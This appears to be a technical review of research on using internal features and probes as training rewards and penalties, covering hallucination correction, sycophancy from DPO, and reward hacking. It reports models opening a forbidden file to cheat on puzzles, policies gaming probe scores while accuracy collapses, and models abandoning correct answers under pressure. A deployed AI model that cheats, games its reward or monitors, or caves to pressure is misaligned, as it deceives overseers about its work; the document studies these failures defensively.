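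The adjustable penalty rises whenever retractions exceed 40 per cent of the total. Averaged over three runs, the policy was successfully retracting 50 per cent of the hallucinations that the probes had caught after 60 training steps, and correcting only 3 per cent. By step 360, it was retracting 36 per cent and correcting 17 per cent. Without the penalty, the policy would probably have kept retracting nearly everything, since retracting doesn't require knowing the right answer.

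### Where the fall in hallucinations comes from

The headline result is a 58 per cent fall in hallucinations. It applies to a system in which the probes monitor the policy's answer as it writes, and the policy inserts a correction or retraction after each flagged claim before continuing. For each of these, the policy writes 32 candidates, takes the more popular action and keeps the candidate that the probe scores highest. The full results give these averages over three runs:

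| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Share of the original number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy by itself | 15.8 | 10 points |
| With corrections and retractions inserted | 9.6 | 35 points |
| After subtracting the claims they resolved | 7.4 | 13 points |

Only the first 10 points come from the policy alone. They are a side effect of training, which rewarded the policy for handling flagged claims well and never directly for making fewer false claims. The largest part, 35 points, comes from the policy making fewer false claims after a correction or retraction appears in its answer, possibly because it avoids building on an earlier mistake or becomes more careful in general. The last 13 points are the hallucinations the policy corrected or retracted, minus the true claims it wrongly challenged.

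Much of the 58 per cent reduction doesn't need reinforcement learning. According to Goodfire's own summary of *Features as Rewards*, the original Gemma achieves an in-context reduction of 24.9 per cent using the same monitor and inserting its own corrections. Its overall reduction is about 31 per cent, so training and the selection among 32 candidates account for roughly 27 of the 58 points. A developer who released the trained model without the probes would get only the 10 per cent reduction.

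When it wrote without insertions, the trained policy did not exploit the hallucination score by making fewer claims. It averaged 63.4 per answer, against 63.6 for the original. With insertions, the number fell to 59.1. The claims could also have become less informative, so the researchers had Gemini compare 999 pairs of answers on accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity. It preferred the trained policy's answer in 50.9 per cent of them. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point fall on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

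The detailed results show that training taught Gemma to give up true claims whenever the monitor wrongly flagged them, because maintaining a claim earned nothing even when it was true. Gemma maintained about 38 per cent of these claims before training and almost none afterwards. The system loses about 0.9 true claims per answer this way but resolves 3.1 hallucinations, so the net effect is still positive, though it might not be with a less precise monitor.

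The insertions derailed about 3 per cent of answers. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real case, the policy first accurately corrected a detail. Later it wrote that it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it had written.

### The grader, the cost and the alternatives

Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the probes' training data and also graded the final results. If it tends to mark some kind of false claim as true, the probes will learn the same error, the policy can earn reward by making such claims, and the evaluation will miss them. The researchers checked more than 500 random examples by hand, which limits how common ordinary mistakes could have been but is weaker protection against errors that training made more common. A different grader, or human fact-checkers reviewing the final answers, would have made the 58 per cent figure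 more convincing.

Over the first 300 steps, the policy needed about 9.8 million rewards. Having Gemini check each one would have cost $344,064, at $35 per thousand web searches. Computing the rewards with probes cost $3,818 in rented processor time, about one-ninetieth as much, though this comparison is incomplete.

This ignores the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Checking five million claims twice, ten at a time, takes about a million searches, and grading the corrections and retractions takes about 660,000 more. At the same price, those searches cost roughly $58,000. On this rough count, the first training run would cost a fifth or a sixth as much as using Gemini directly. Later runs can reuse the probes, so the advantage grows with every run. However, a policy might learn more from each of Gemini's verdicts than from a probe's imitation of them, in which case it would need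 fewer verdicts.

Two alternatives that used less compute did worse. One was to fine-tune Gemma on the same graded corrections and retractions, without reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model made 39 per cent fewer hallucinations with insertions, but as many as before when it wrote by itself. The researchers ran this experiment only once.

The other alternative was to have Gemma rate its own corrections from 1 to 10. Using the probes to choose among 256 candidates from the original model successfully corrected or retracted 34 per cent of the caught hallucinations, compared with 22 per cent using Gemma's ratings. In an earlier version of the experiment, a policy trained on such ratings hallucinated more than before. The researchers conclude that Gemma's activations contain a good ranking of the candidates that it can't express in words. They may be right, but the probes were trained on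 more than 600,000 graded examples and the prompted judge on none, so a judge fine-tuned on the same examples would be a fairer comparison.

### Penalising a forbidden shortcut

The feature supplies the main reward in RLFR and in an experiment by Fel and colleagues on harmful requests. In another of their experiments, a feature penalty corrects a task reward that favours cheating. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model reads the numbers from a file and submits expressions until one is right. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target. The exact target is in a second file, which the prompt forbids the model to open.

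A model that solves the puzzle on its nth attempt earns

r = 0.8 + 0.2/n

which is 1.0 for the first attempt and 0.9 for the second. Failure earns nothing. The reward is the same whether or not the model opened the forbidden file, and peeking makes it easy to succeed on the first attempt. There is also a permitted way to do so, because the target is always the lowest number in the range and the model can learn this.

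The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at each puzzle (here 32) and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. For each attempt, Fel and colleagues projected the activations onto a direction for cheating and took the maximum over all tokens. They then standardised these maxima within the group, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, to get the score s. The policy trained on

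r′ = r − λ_g · s, with λ_g = λ · min(1, σ_g/σ_ref) and λ = 0.4

where σ_g is the standard deviation of the task rewards in the group and σ_ref is its value at the start of training.

Suppose two attempts both earn 1.0, but one model peeked and has a score of +1.2, while the other did not and has a score of −0.8. If the penalty is at full strength, the rewards become

1.0 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.52
1.0 − 0.4 × (−0.8) = 1.32

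The task reward treated the two attempts as equal, and now GRPO favours the honest one.

If all the rewards in a group are equal, σ_g is zero and so is the penalty. This helps late in training, when every attempt may be honest and successful, because standardising would otherwise magnify tiny differences between their scores and the policy would train on noise. But the penalty is also zero if every attempt peeks and earns 1.0. This version of the penalty can therefore stop cheating from spreading, but would do little to reverse it once every attempt cheats.

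With ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts that opened the forbidden file rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. A penalty based on a random direction did not change this, so adding a standardised score to the reward is not enough by itself. With penalties based on the real directions, the policy nearly stopped opening the file within about ten updates, and honest solving reached 0.96 to 0.98 by the end of training. This held whether the score came from the policy with gradients attached, the policy with gradients detached, or a frozen reader built on a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B. The choice did affect how well the original probe still worked on the trained policy.

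One of the directions was a probe fitted to moments when the untrained model used a tool in a permitted or forbidden way. The other was a difference of means between proper and cheating solutions to invented software tasks. The second also worked, even though its examples had nothing to do with Countdown, which suggests that one direction can cover several kinds of cheating, including some that the developer hasn't seen.

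Fel and colleagues also tried computing the group's average after discarding every attempt that peeked. This prevented cheating in only one of three runs, even though the filter identified these attempts without error. The likely reason is that discarding an attempt only withholds the reward for peeking, whereas a penalty also trains the policy away from it.

Opening a file is easy to log, but the experiment has no baseline that subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever it happens. The result shows that a feature penalty can suppress cheating, but this simpler rule might have worked as well. Features would be more valuable for kinds of cheating that leave no such record. The test was also easy because honest play could earn as much as peeking. A harder test would be a task where cheating earns more than any honest solution could.

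The effects carried over to a task the policies had not trained on. Fel and colleagues gave the policies 512 chess puzzles and a forbidden file containing the best move.

| Policy | Opened the forbidden file | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary GRPO on Countdown | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty read from the policy | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty read from the frozen reader | at most 0.4% | 71% |

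The rise in honest solving to 71 per cent can't come only from attempts that would otherwise have peeked, because turning all of those into honest solutions would have raised the rate to only 56 per cent. Countdown training probably also taught the policies something general, such as how to work with files and submit answers in this kind of environment. The two tasks have the same layout, with a forbidden file named in the prompt, so the result doesn't show whether the policies would avoid a shortcut that nobody had told them to avoid.

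## Using features to regularise training on preference pairs

In reinforcement learning, a feature penalty scores responses that the policy writes. DPO instead trains on fixed preference pairs, and it can make a policy more sycophantic even when hardly any response in those pairs is sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in OLMo 3, a language model with public training data and intermediate checkpoints.

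The 7-billion-parameter version was tested on MMLU multiple-choice questions that it answers correctly, and each answer was then challenged with messages such as "Are you sure?" After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, it switched to a wrong answer 12.5 per cent of the time. After DPO, the next training stage, it did so 31.6 per cent of the time.

Little in the training pairs looks like the cause of the sycophancy. Fel and colleagues had a language model judge the responses, and it flagged less than 1 per cent as sycophantic, with more of those among the rejected responses than the chosen ones. Blank and colleagues looked for the wider category of agreement with any view the user had expressed, and found it in 5.9 per cent of chosen responses and 6.4 per cent of rejected ones. Users make a factual correction in only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs, and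 the model never wrongly gives in.

### Learning from the difference between two models

About half of the pairs come from delta learning, in which a strong model (here Qwen3-32B) writes every chosen response and a weak model (Qwen3-0.6B) writes every rejected one. The policy is supposed to learn from the difference in quality, but the two models also differ in sycophancy. Qwen3-32B gives in to challenges 13.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for Qwen3-0.6B. Blank and colleagues propose that DPO passes both differences on to the policy.

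The mathematics of DPO suggests why. The policy's implicit reward for a response is β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. If a model C writes every chosen response and a model R every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is

log[p_C(y|x) / p_R(y|x)]

which is high for any response that is much more probable under C than under R. A behaviour can therefore earn a large reward while being rare in both models. For sycophancy, Blank and colleagues approximated this reward by the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' rates, which is about 3.1 for the two Qwen models. They trained 15 policies on responses from different pairs of models, and this one number explained 76 per cent of the variance in the policies' sycophancy.

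Larger models are often both more capable and more sycophantic, so the policies could have been responding to the gap in ability. The OLMo 2 family helps to separate the two explanations, because its 7-billion-parameter model gives in more often than its 32-billion-parameter one (46.4 against 27.1 per cent). The new policy's rate of giving in rose from 12.5 to 17.9 per cent when the smaller model's responses were the chosen ones, and was 11.9 per cent when the larger model's were. This is only one family, but the result suggests that the policies were responding to sycophancy rather than ability.

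The next table shows how often OLMo 3 gave in after different kinds of training, depending on whether the user's challenge suggested a particular wrong answer.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | No answer suggested | Wrong answer suggested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| DPO on all pairs | 31.6% | 96.7% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs only | 38.1% | 98.7% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs, labels reversed | 0.6% | 81.7% |
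| DPO on pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from 23 models | 21.1% | 97.0% |
| Imitating the chosen responses only | 21.3% | 98.2% |

After DPO on the Qwen pairs, the policy gave in nearly three times as often as Qwen3-32B, so it was not just copying the stronger model. Training it to imitate the chosen responses, without the rejected ones, made it give in more often too, but the increase was less than half that from full DPO. Reversing the labels almost eliminated switching when the user suggested no answer, but it also cut MMLU accuracy from 56 to 39 per cent, partly because many responses ran past the test's length limit.

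The right-hand column offers some evidence in a disagreement about where sycophancy comes from. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at every training stage of three open models, on three other benchmarks. In OLMo 3, scores were already between 60 and 84 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO added only 2 to 4 percentage points on each benchmark. Across all three models, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons.

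Both findings can be right. Before DPO, OLMo 3 already gave in almost every time the user suggested a wrong answer, so DPO could hardly make this worse. DPO did make the model more likely to give in to weaker pressure. A penalty during DPO can prevent that increase, but reducing the behaviour that was there before DPO would require changes to the earlier training stages.

Yang and colleagues also found that chosen responses score higher on average than rejected ones along a sycophancy direction. A faint signal may therefore be spread across the whole dataset, too weak to see in any one response, which would explain why filtering fails. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs that best matched the change in the model's activations on sycophantic answers, and sycophancy stayed about the same. Training on a random 75,000 of the Qwen pairs was enough to raise the sycophancy rate to 31.1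 per cent, so a filter would have to discard most of the data.

The simplest remedy is to take the chosen and rejected responses from models with similar sycophancy rates, as Blank and colleagues recommend. Tülu 3, another open model, became slightly less sycophantic during its official DPO stage, which used pairs selected by a GPT judge. When the researchers used responses from the two Qwen models instead, its sycophancy rate rose from 11.4 to 27.0 per cent. But generating new responses is expensive, and the strong model may be the best source of everything else the developer wants to teach.

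### Penalising reliance on the sycophancy direction

Fel and colleagues leave the pairs as they are and penalise the preference margin m for depending on sycophancy. They have several ways to measure this dependence, and the most successful one for sycophancy is called gradient × input. For an activation z and a sycophancy direction v of length one, it is

a = (∇m · v)(z · v)

The first factor is the slope of the margin along v, or how fast m rises when the activation moves in that direction. The second is how far the activation already extends along v. The training loss is

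L = −log σ(m) + λ · average of a²

For example, if the slope is 0.5 and the activation's component along v is 2, their product is 1, so nulling v would lower the margin by about 1. With λ = 0.3, the penalty is 0.3 × 1² = 0.3. If training halves the slope, the product falls to 0.5 and the penalty to 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.075. For a linear reward head, the product is exactly the amount (w · p)(p · h) that nulling subtracts from the score. In a deep network it is approximate, because the slope changes as the activation moves.

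In a run that they describe in detail, the researchers estimated v from 4,706 conversations in which the model first answered correctly and the user then challenged it. The direction is the difference of means between replies in which the model gave in and those in which it held its answer. They then trained on about 125,000 of the Qwen pairs. One update works like this:

1. The policy and a fixed copy of the starting model process 128 preference pairs. Their log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses give the margin m for each pair.
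2. A first backward pass computes the gradient of m with respect to the policy's activations after block 17 of its 32 blocks.
3. The program multiplies slope by activation along v at each token and averages the top tenth of tokens in each response.
4. It squares the result, multiplies it by λ and adds it to the ordinary DPO loss.
5. A second backward pass adjusts the policy's weights to reduce the total.

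The update still widens the margin wherever the chosen response is better in other ways. Widening it through the sycophancy direction is now penalised, so training favours changes that don't use that direction. The researchers recompute v from the same conversations every ten updates, because the model may start to represent sycophancy along a different direction.

### Comparison with other methods

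DPO also improves the model's general abilities, and training less to reduce sycophancy loses some of that improvement. Fel and colleagues therefore compared each method with DPO at lower learning rates, which gives a range of tradeoffs between the model before DPO and the model after it. A useful method has to achieve a better tradeoff than these. Ideally, it would combine the starting model's lower sycophancy with the DPO model's benchmark scores.

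Two other methods, tested alongside data filtering and a feature penalty on each response, deliberately make the model sycophantic during training. Inoculation prompting does this with an instruction in the prompt, and preventative steering does it by adding a multiple of the sycophancy direction to the activations. The developer removes the instruction or the added direction after training. The idea is that DPO will train less sycophancy into the weights if the instruction or added direction already produces it.

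| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | On the line |
| Feature penalty on each response | On the line |
| Inoculation prompting | On the line |
| Preventative steering | Better than the line |
| Reliance penalty, gradient × input | Close to the ideal |
| Reliance penalty, shuffle or noise | About as poor as the methods on the line |

With the gradient × input penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of its gains on six benchmarks while its sycophancy stayed near the starting level. The penalty also worked on a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, with the best λ between 0.1 and 1. The evidence is weakest for the largest model because ordinary DPO raised its sycophancy less, leaving less for the penalty to prevent.

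The penalty probably does so little harm because the sycophancy direction is largely unrelated to most of what the model learns from DPO. Throughout training, the cosine between this direction and the average difference between chosen and rejected activations stayed below 0.1.

The researchers also tested where in the network the penalty took effect. They took the model from ordinary DPO and replaced five consecutive blocks with the corresponding blocks from the penalised model. When these blocks ended at or just after the penalised layer, the swap produced up to 76 per cent of the reduction in sycophancy and changed the average benchmark score by at most 0.6 points. Swapping single blocks after that layer produced none of the reduction.

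These results concern one behaviour, giving up a correct answer under pressure, and the direction came from conversations like those in the test. They don't show whether the penalty would also reduce flattery or agreement with the user's opinions. It is also unclear what the direction measures on ordinary training text. The tokens that activated it most looked much like those for a random direction, and a language model asked to describe them mostly mentioned formatting and sentence boundaries. Penalising a random direction equally hard would help show how much the effect depends on the direction's link to sycophancy.

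### Why some reliance penalties failed

The shuffle penalty replaces the activation's component along v with that of another example and measures how much the margin changes. The noise penalty adds a random amount along v instead. Fel and colleagues suspect that these variants failed because they need some sign of the behaviour in the data, whereas gradient × input and preventative steering change the direction of the training gradient.

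The linear case makes this easier to assess. If a score is linear in the activations with weights w, all three variants penalise (w · v)², multiplied by a different constant:

- gradient × input: the average of (z · v)²
- shuffle: twice the variance of z · v
- noise: the variance of the added noise

Suppose z · v is close to 10 for every response, with a standard deviation of 1. The constant is then 101 for gradient × input but only 2 for shuffle, because swapping nearly equal values changes little. This agrees with the results on Waterbirds, where the background varies between pictures. Shuffle was the best variant there when the whole image encoder was trained and a middle layer was penalised, with 93.8 per cent worst-group accuracy against 85.9 for gradient × input.

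However, a larger λ can make up for a small constant, and the researcher sets the size of the noise directly, so the explanation is incomplete, at least for the noise penalty. The linear case also predicts that preventative steering does nothing if the model has an adjustable bias, because the bias can cancel a fixed shift in every score. Preventative steering did help in OLMo 3, so results for linear models are only a rough guide here.

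### Explaining a concept away

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, offer a common account of filtering, inoculation prompting, steering and feature penalties. They treat the reward as a sum of contributions from separate concepts, where c_i(x, y) is the score of a classifier for concept i. The best policy under a KL penalty then satisfies

log π(y|x) = log π_ref(y|x) + (1/β) Σ log c_i(x, y) + constant

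If annotators tend to choose sycophantic responses, one of the terms in the sum stands for sycophancy. To "explain away" this term means to account for it by something other than a lasting change to the policy. A filter removes the pairs in which sycophancy predicts the choice. An inoculation prompt or a steering vector makes sycophantic responses more likely to begin with, so training on those choices changes the policy less. A feature penalty subtracts the term from the reward.

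For DPO, one can work out what this subtraction does. If the policy should maximise r − λs, where s is the feature score, the usual derivation gives the loss

L = −log σ(m + λ[s(y_c) − s(y_r)])

When the chosen response has the higher feature score, the feature already accounts for part of the preference, so the margin doesn't have to grow as much. In gradient descent, each pair's influence is proportional to

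1 − σ(m + λ[s(y_c) − s(y_r)])

At the start of training m is zero, so a pair with equal feature scores has a weight of 0.5, the same as without the penalty. If the chosen response scores higher and the term in λ is 2, the weight falls to 0.12. The penalty changes how much a pair counts, but not the direction in which that pair moves the policy. If the two responses in every pair have the same sycophancy score, the penalty has no effect, however large λ is. The OLMo 3 data come close to this case. If the probe scores differ for an irrelevant reason, such as formatting, the penalty reweights the pairs for that reason.

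### Where penalising single responses works

Bhalla and colleagues first tested the four methods on traits they had added to the training data. They rewrote the responses to 5 per cent of the prompts in a Llama-3.1-8B model's fine-tuning data to show a trait such as cheerfulness, overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. They also generated new pairs for 5 per cent of the prompts in its preference data, with only the chosen response showing the trait. After the goblin training, about half of the model's answers to benchmark questions mentioned goblins. All four methods reduced the traits, although removing individual tokens worked less well for broad traits like cheerfulness, which don't depend on particular words.

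They then used SAE features to predict what the model would learn from ordinary preference data. They grouped features that tend to be active together, measured how much each group differed between chosen and rejected responses, and compared this with how the model's responses changed during DPO. The predictions explained 90 per cent of the variance in differences between groups of pairs on similar topics, and 58 per cent of the variance in effects limited to particular kinds of prompt, many of which made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data.

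DPO on the OLMo 3 preference data lowered refusals of harmful prompts, as predicted. A feature penalty, with its sign reversed to reward refusal, was the most consistent remedy across four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. It could raise refusals above their level before DPO, which filtering can't do because it only removes examples. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering towards refusal on the chosen responses weakened the effect of the refusal direction on the trained model, while steering on the rejected responses worked better.

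Formatting was also easy to reduce, but it was hard to reduce one element without affecting others. When the researchers used a linear probe to target one element, such as bold text, the model also used fewer tables and emojis. The probe apparently detected heavy formatting in general. SAE features were more specific but reduced the targeted element less, perhaps because the SAE had split it across several features and the researchers used only some of them.

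The same methods did poorly on narrower behaviours. DPO made the model more sycophantic about users' physics theories, more willing to write questionable fan fiction, better at recognising benchmark questions and more likely to add invented links to answers on sensitive topics. The best intervention for each behaviour reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. On general sycophancy tests, a stronger feature penalty brought the score back to roughly its level before DPO, but no lower. Beyond a certain strength, the penalty only reduced benchmark accuracy. By contrast, rewarding playfulness in the same way made the model steadily more playful, though accuracy gradually fell.

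Bhalla and colleagues conclude that this kind of method needs data with enough signal for the concept, and that the concept must be separable from others the developer wants to keep. For the DPO loss above, the first condition means that the chosen and rejected responses must differ in the feature score. Goblins, bold text and refusals meet this condition because a response either contains them or doesn't. Giving in to a challenge mostly fails it because nearly all the pairs in OLMo 3 answer a single message, which leaves no opportunity to give in.

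In reinforcement learning, a feature penalty likewise requires the policy's own attempts at a prompt to differ. At the start of the Countdown experiment, about 15 per cent of attempts opened the forbidden file, so the penalty could favour those that did not. To apply a feature penalty to sycophancy under pressure, a developer would have to add conversations in which users push back and the policy sometimes gives in. The reliance penalty worked without such conversations in the preference data, although the researchers still needed them to estimate the direction.

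### Regularising without naming a feature

A regulariser can also act on a reward model's hidden representation without using named features. InfoRM, for example, limits the information in the model's internal summary of a response. Because the model is still trained to predict the annotators' choices, the summary tends to keep what helps with that and lose the rest, which can include many irrelevant details that nobody has thought to list. But if annotators like flattery, it helps to predict their choices, so training favours keeping it. A developer who names flattery as a feature can remove it even though it predicts the labels, then test whether the score still depends on it. Naming features does nothing about concepts that nobody has named, so a developer could reasonably use both methods.

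## How a policy raises the feature score without doing the intended thing

Researchers usually check a feature by measuring how well it predicts the behaviour they care about in text they already have. A policy trained on the feature's score can learn to raise it in ways that are rare or absent in that text. For example, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, trained a probe that ranked correct puzzle solutions above wrong ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98). When they used the probe's score as the only reward, the policy's average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while its accuracy fell from 57 to 32 per cent.

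### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

Researchers validate features on ordinary text, but optimisation pushes the policy away from such text. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better can learn to reward length without limit. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, past the point where extra length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen policies do this in other experiments, and they think failures of this kind explain most of the eventual fall in their gold scores.

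The same can happen with responses the starting policy rarely produces. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example with three possible responses to a prompt. The reward is 60 per cent true acceptability and 40 per cent irrelevant score.

| Response | Probability | Acceptability | Irrelevant score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
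| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

If we weight each response by its probability, the correlation between reward and acceptability is 0.88. Response C is too rare to affect this figure much, but it has the highest reward and the lowest acceptability. A developer who draws 64 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward will get C 73 per cent of the time.

A feature can also reflect several causes at once. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, 99 per cent of the high-reward answers contained a boxed final answer and all of them finished their reasoning section, compared with 69 and 83 per cent of the low-reward answers. Together with length, these two properties separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.70. A policy trained on features chosen from this contrast could raise its score by finishing its reasoning and boxing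 an answer every time, even when the answer was wrong. Formatting features rose with the reward in a similar way in Du and colleagues' maths run.

Sometimes the feature is an effect of quality. Suppose informative answers are longer because they contain more information. Length then predicts quality, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. If the policy pads its answers, length stops being a reliable measure of quality, even when the answers stay within the ordinary range of lengths.

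Finally, a feature leaves out most of what makes a response good. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that combined the numbers of citations and legal terms with the response's length. They counted these in the text instead of reading them from activations, but like a feature reward, their reward ignored whether the answer was right. On 320 test questions, citations and legal terms each became about eleven times as common, and the average length rose from 107 to 193 words. The share of responses that gave an answer in the required format fell from 90 to 11 per cent, and accuracy fell from 50 to 7 per cent.

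The policy had not clearly become worse at law. On the 35 or so questions it still answered, it was right 66 per cent of the time, up from 56 per cent before training, though the sample is too small to show an improvement. Responses were limited to 256 tokens and had to end with the answer. The reward for length kept rising beyond that limit, so most responses hit the limit before reaching the answer. The policy may also have learned to avoid giving a definite answer, and Sahoo and Shenk suggest checking this by testing it with a higher limit.

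### A worked model

A small model shows how a useful feature can turn harmful as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose every response has two properties, substance u and style s. In the starting policy's responses, they are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The feature and the true value of a response are

f = 0.6u + 0.8s
V = u − 0.2s²

More substance always raises the reward. The penalty for style grows with the square of its distance from its usual level, so extreme styles lower the reward much more than small deviations do.

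On the starting policy's responses, f looks like a reasonable feature. Its covariance with V is 0.6, since s and s² are uncorrelated. The variance of f is 1 and the variance of V is 1.08, so their correlation is 0.6/√1.08, or about 0.58.

Now let the policy maximise f under a KL penalty with coefficient β, and write t = 1/β for the strength of optimisation. The best policy multiplies the probability of each response by exp(tf) and rescales. This moves the average of u to 0.6t and the average of s to 0.8t, and leaves both variances at 1. The average of s² rises from 1 to 1 + 0.64t², so

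change in average V = 0.6t − 0.128t²

The KL divergence from the starting policy is t²/2 nats. The average feature score is t, so it rises without limit as t increases.

| Strength t (= average feature score) | KL, nats | Change in value | Correlation of f with V in the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| 2.34 | 2.7 | +0.70 | 0 |
| 4 | 8.0 | +0.35 | −0.26 |
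| 4.69 | 11.0 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 6 | 18.0 | −1.01 | −0.43 |

The value peaks at t = 2.34 and falls below its starting level after t = 4.69. The change in value is d(0.85 − 0.26d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. This has the same form as the formula Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling.

The last column suggests a way to detect the problem. The covariance of f with V in the policy's current responses is 0.6 − 0.256t, which is also the slope of the value curve. While the correlation is positive, a little more optimisation still helps. The correlation reaches zero at the peak, after which responses with higher feature scores are worse on average. The validation figure of 0.58 describes only the starting policy.

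The initial correlation also doesn't show how far one can safely optimise. If style reduces the value by 0.1s² instead of 0.2s², the initial correlation is almost the same, at 0.59, but the value peaks at t = 4.69. With 0.2s², the value has already fallen back to its starting level at that point.

Best-of-n sampling can easily miss the decline. Picking the best of 64 responses by f gives an average feature score of about 2.34, which is near the peak. A developer who tested the feature with 64 candidates, the number Fein and colleagues used, would see an improvement and no sign of the decline under stronger optimisation.

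The model probably understates how much of its score a real policy can get from style. The average of each property moves in proportion to its weight in f and to its variance, and the model gives substance and style equal variance. A real language model can change its style much more easily than it can become more knowledgeable.

### A near-perfect probe as the only reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy's policy was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, already trained to solve Countdown puzzles. Their probe read the policy's activations at the end of its reasoning. Using the probe to choose among 16 solutions raised accuracy from 54.9 to 67.0 per cent. They then continued training the policy with the probe's score as the reward, and used a rule-based checker only to measure accuracy.

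| Training step | Probe score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% |

For the first 20 steps, the probe score rose and accuracy held steady, so a short trial run would have looked harmless. In a second run, started from a weaker policy, accuracy began to fall almost immediately and dropped from 30 to 17 per cent by the end, while the probe score again reached 0.99.

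To see what the second policy had learned, Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven markers of an orderly solution, such as "step by step" and numbered steps. In responses from the policy that supplied the probe's training data, the number of markers correlated with correctness at 0.32, and 15 per cent of responses had at least three. After training on the probe, every response had at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. One response with neatly laid-out reasoning gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84, for a target of 25.

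The first policy learned to write many alternative answers in each response, while the second learned to commit to one answer early, so penalising one exploit would not have prevented the other. The probe also read activations from recent checkpoints of the policy, so some of the rise in the probe's score may have come from changes in the activations themselves.

Multiplying the probe's score by the checker's score prevented the collapse. The checker gives a readable but wrong answer 0.1, so such an answer could earn at most 0.1, whatever its probe score. The policy trained on this product was 61.1 per cent accurate on its first answer, compared with 58.3 per cent for one trained on the checker alone, but the difference was not significant in the more conservative of two tests. This method also requires a checker, but developers are most interested in feature rewards for tasks that have none.

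### Two tests with SAE features

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested SAE features as a reward for a robot policy, Octo, in simulation. The features seemed promising because they varied with the task and the phase of a movement, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. Without any training, the researchers had the policy propose several short action sequences and chose the one with the highest feature score.

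The chosen sequences had much higher feature scores than random ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes. Choosing sequences at random or by random features also gave one success in four. The robot succeeded in all four when Octo acted normally, and in three with the researchers' sampling procedure but no reranking.

Four episodes are too few to draw conclusions from the difference between one success and three. But choosing actions at random did as badly as choosing them by the features, which suggests that reranking by any criterion disrupted the robot's movements and that the features contributed nothing useful. Without the random controls, one might conclude that the features had picked harmful actions.

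In the second test, the features seemed to help a little. The documentation for *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* reports results from mechreward, an open-source project from 2026 that uses features as rewards for maths problems. The developers built two readouts of correctness. One added up the ten SAE features most associated with correct solutions and subtracted the ten most associated with wrong ones. The other measured how closely activations in an earlier layer matched a difference-of-means direction between correct and wrong solutions. On 100 new problems, the rank correlation with correctness was 0.540 for the SAE features and 0.508 for the direction.

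They then trained Qwen3.5-4B for 100 steps with a reward for correct answers, either alone or with one of the readouts added.

| Reward | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 64% | 74% |
| With the SAE readout | 64% | 76% |
| With the difference-of-means readout | 64% | 65% |

The developers attribute the 11-point gap to the difference of means also capturing difficulty, length and style, which the SAE filtered out. That is plausible, but they didn't report whether the weaker policy's responses had changed in length or style. They also tested on only 100 questions with one random seed, and the gap is about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could explain some or all of it. The readouts came from different layers and have different natural scales, so using the same λ of 0.1 for both may have given one much more influence than the other. The developers also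 didn't test random features, which might have matched the SAE readout's two-point gain. In a longer run, the SAE version rose from 64 to 83 per cent on 500 questions, but no comparison run rewarded only correct answers, so it is unclear how much the features contributed.

The developers had first tried features that were active around words such as "however", "wait" and "let me", which they called reasoning features. Amplifying the top five lowered accuracy by 8 points on 50 questions, and none of the five differed strongly between correct and wrong solutions. Despite the label, rewarding these features would probably have taught the policy to sound thoughtful rather than to reason better.

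### Finding overrated text before training

Developers can also use features to look for a reward model's weaknesses before any policy exploits them. In 2024, researchers tried this with SAEs on an openly available preference model, a reward model trained on people's choices. They estimated how much each feature changed the score, read the texts in which the most influential features were active, and wrote new responses to activate those features.

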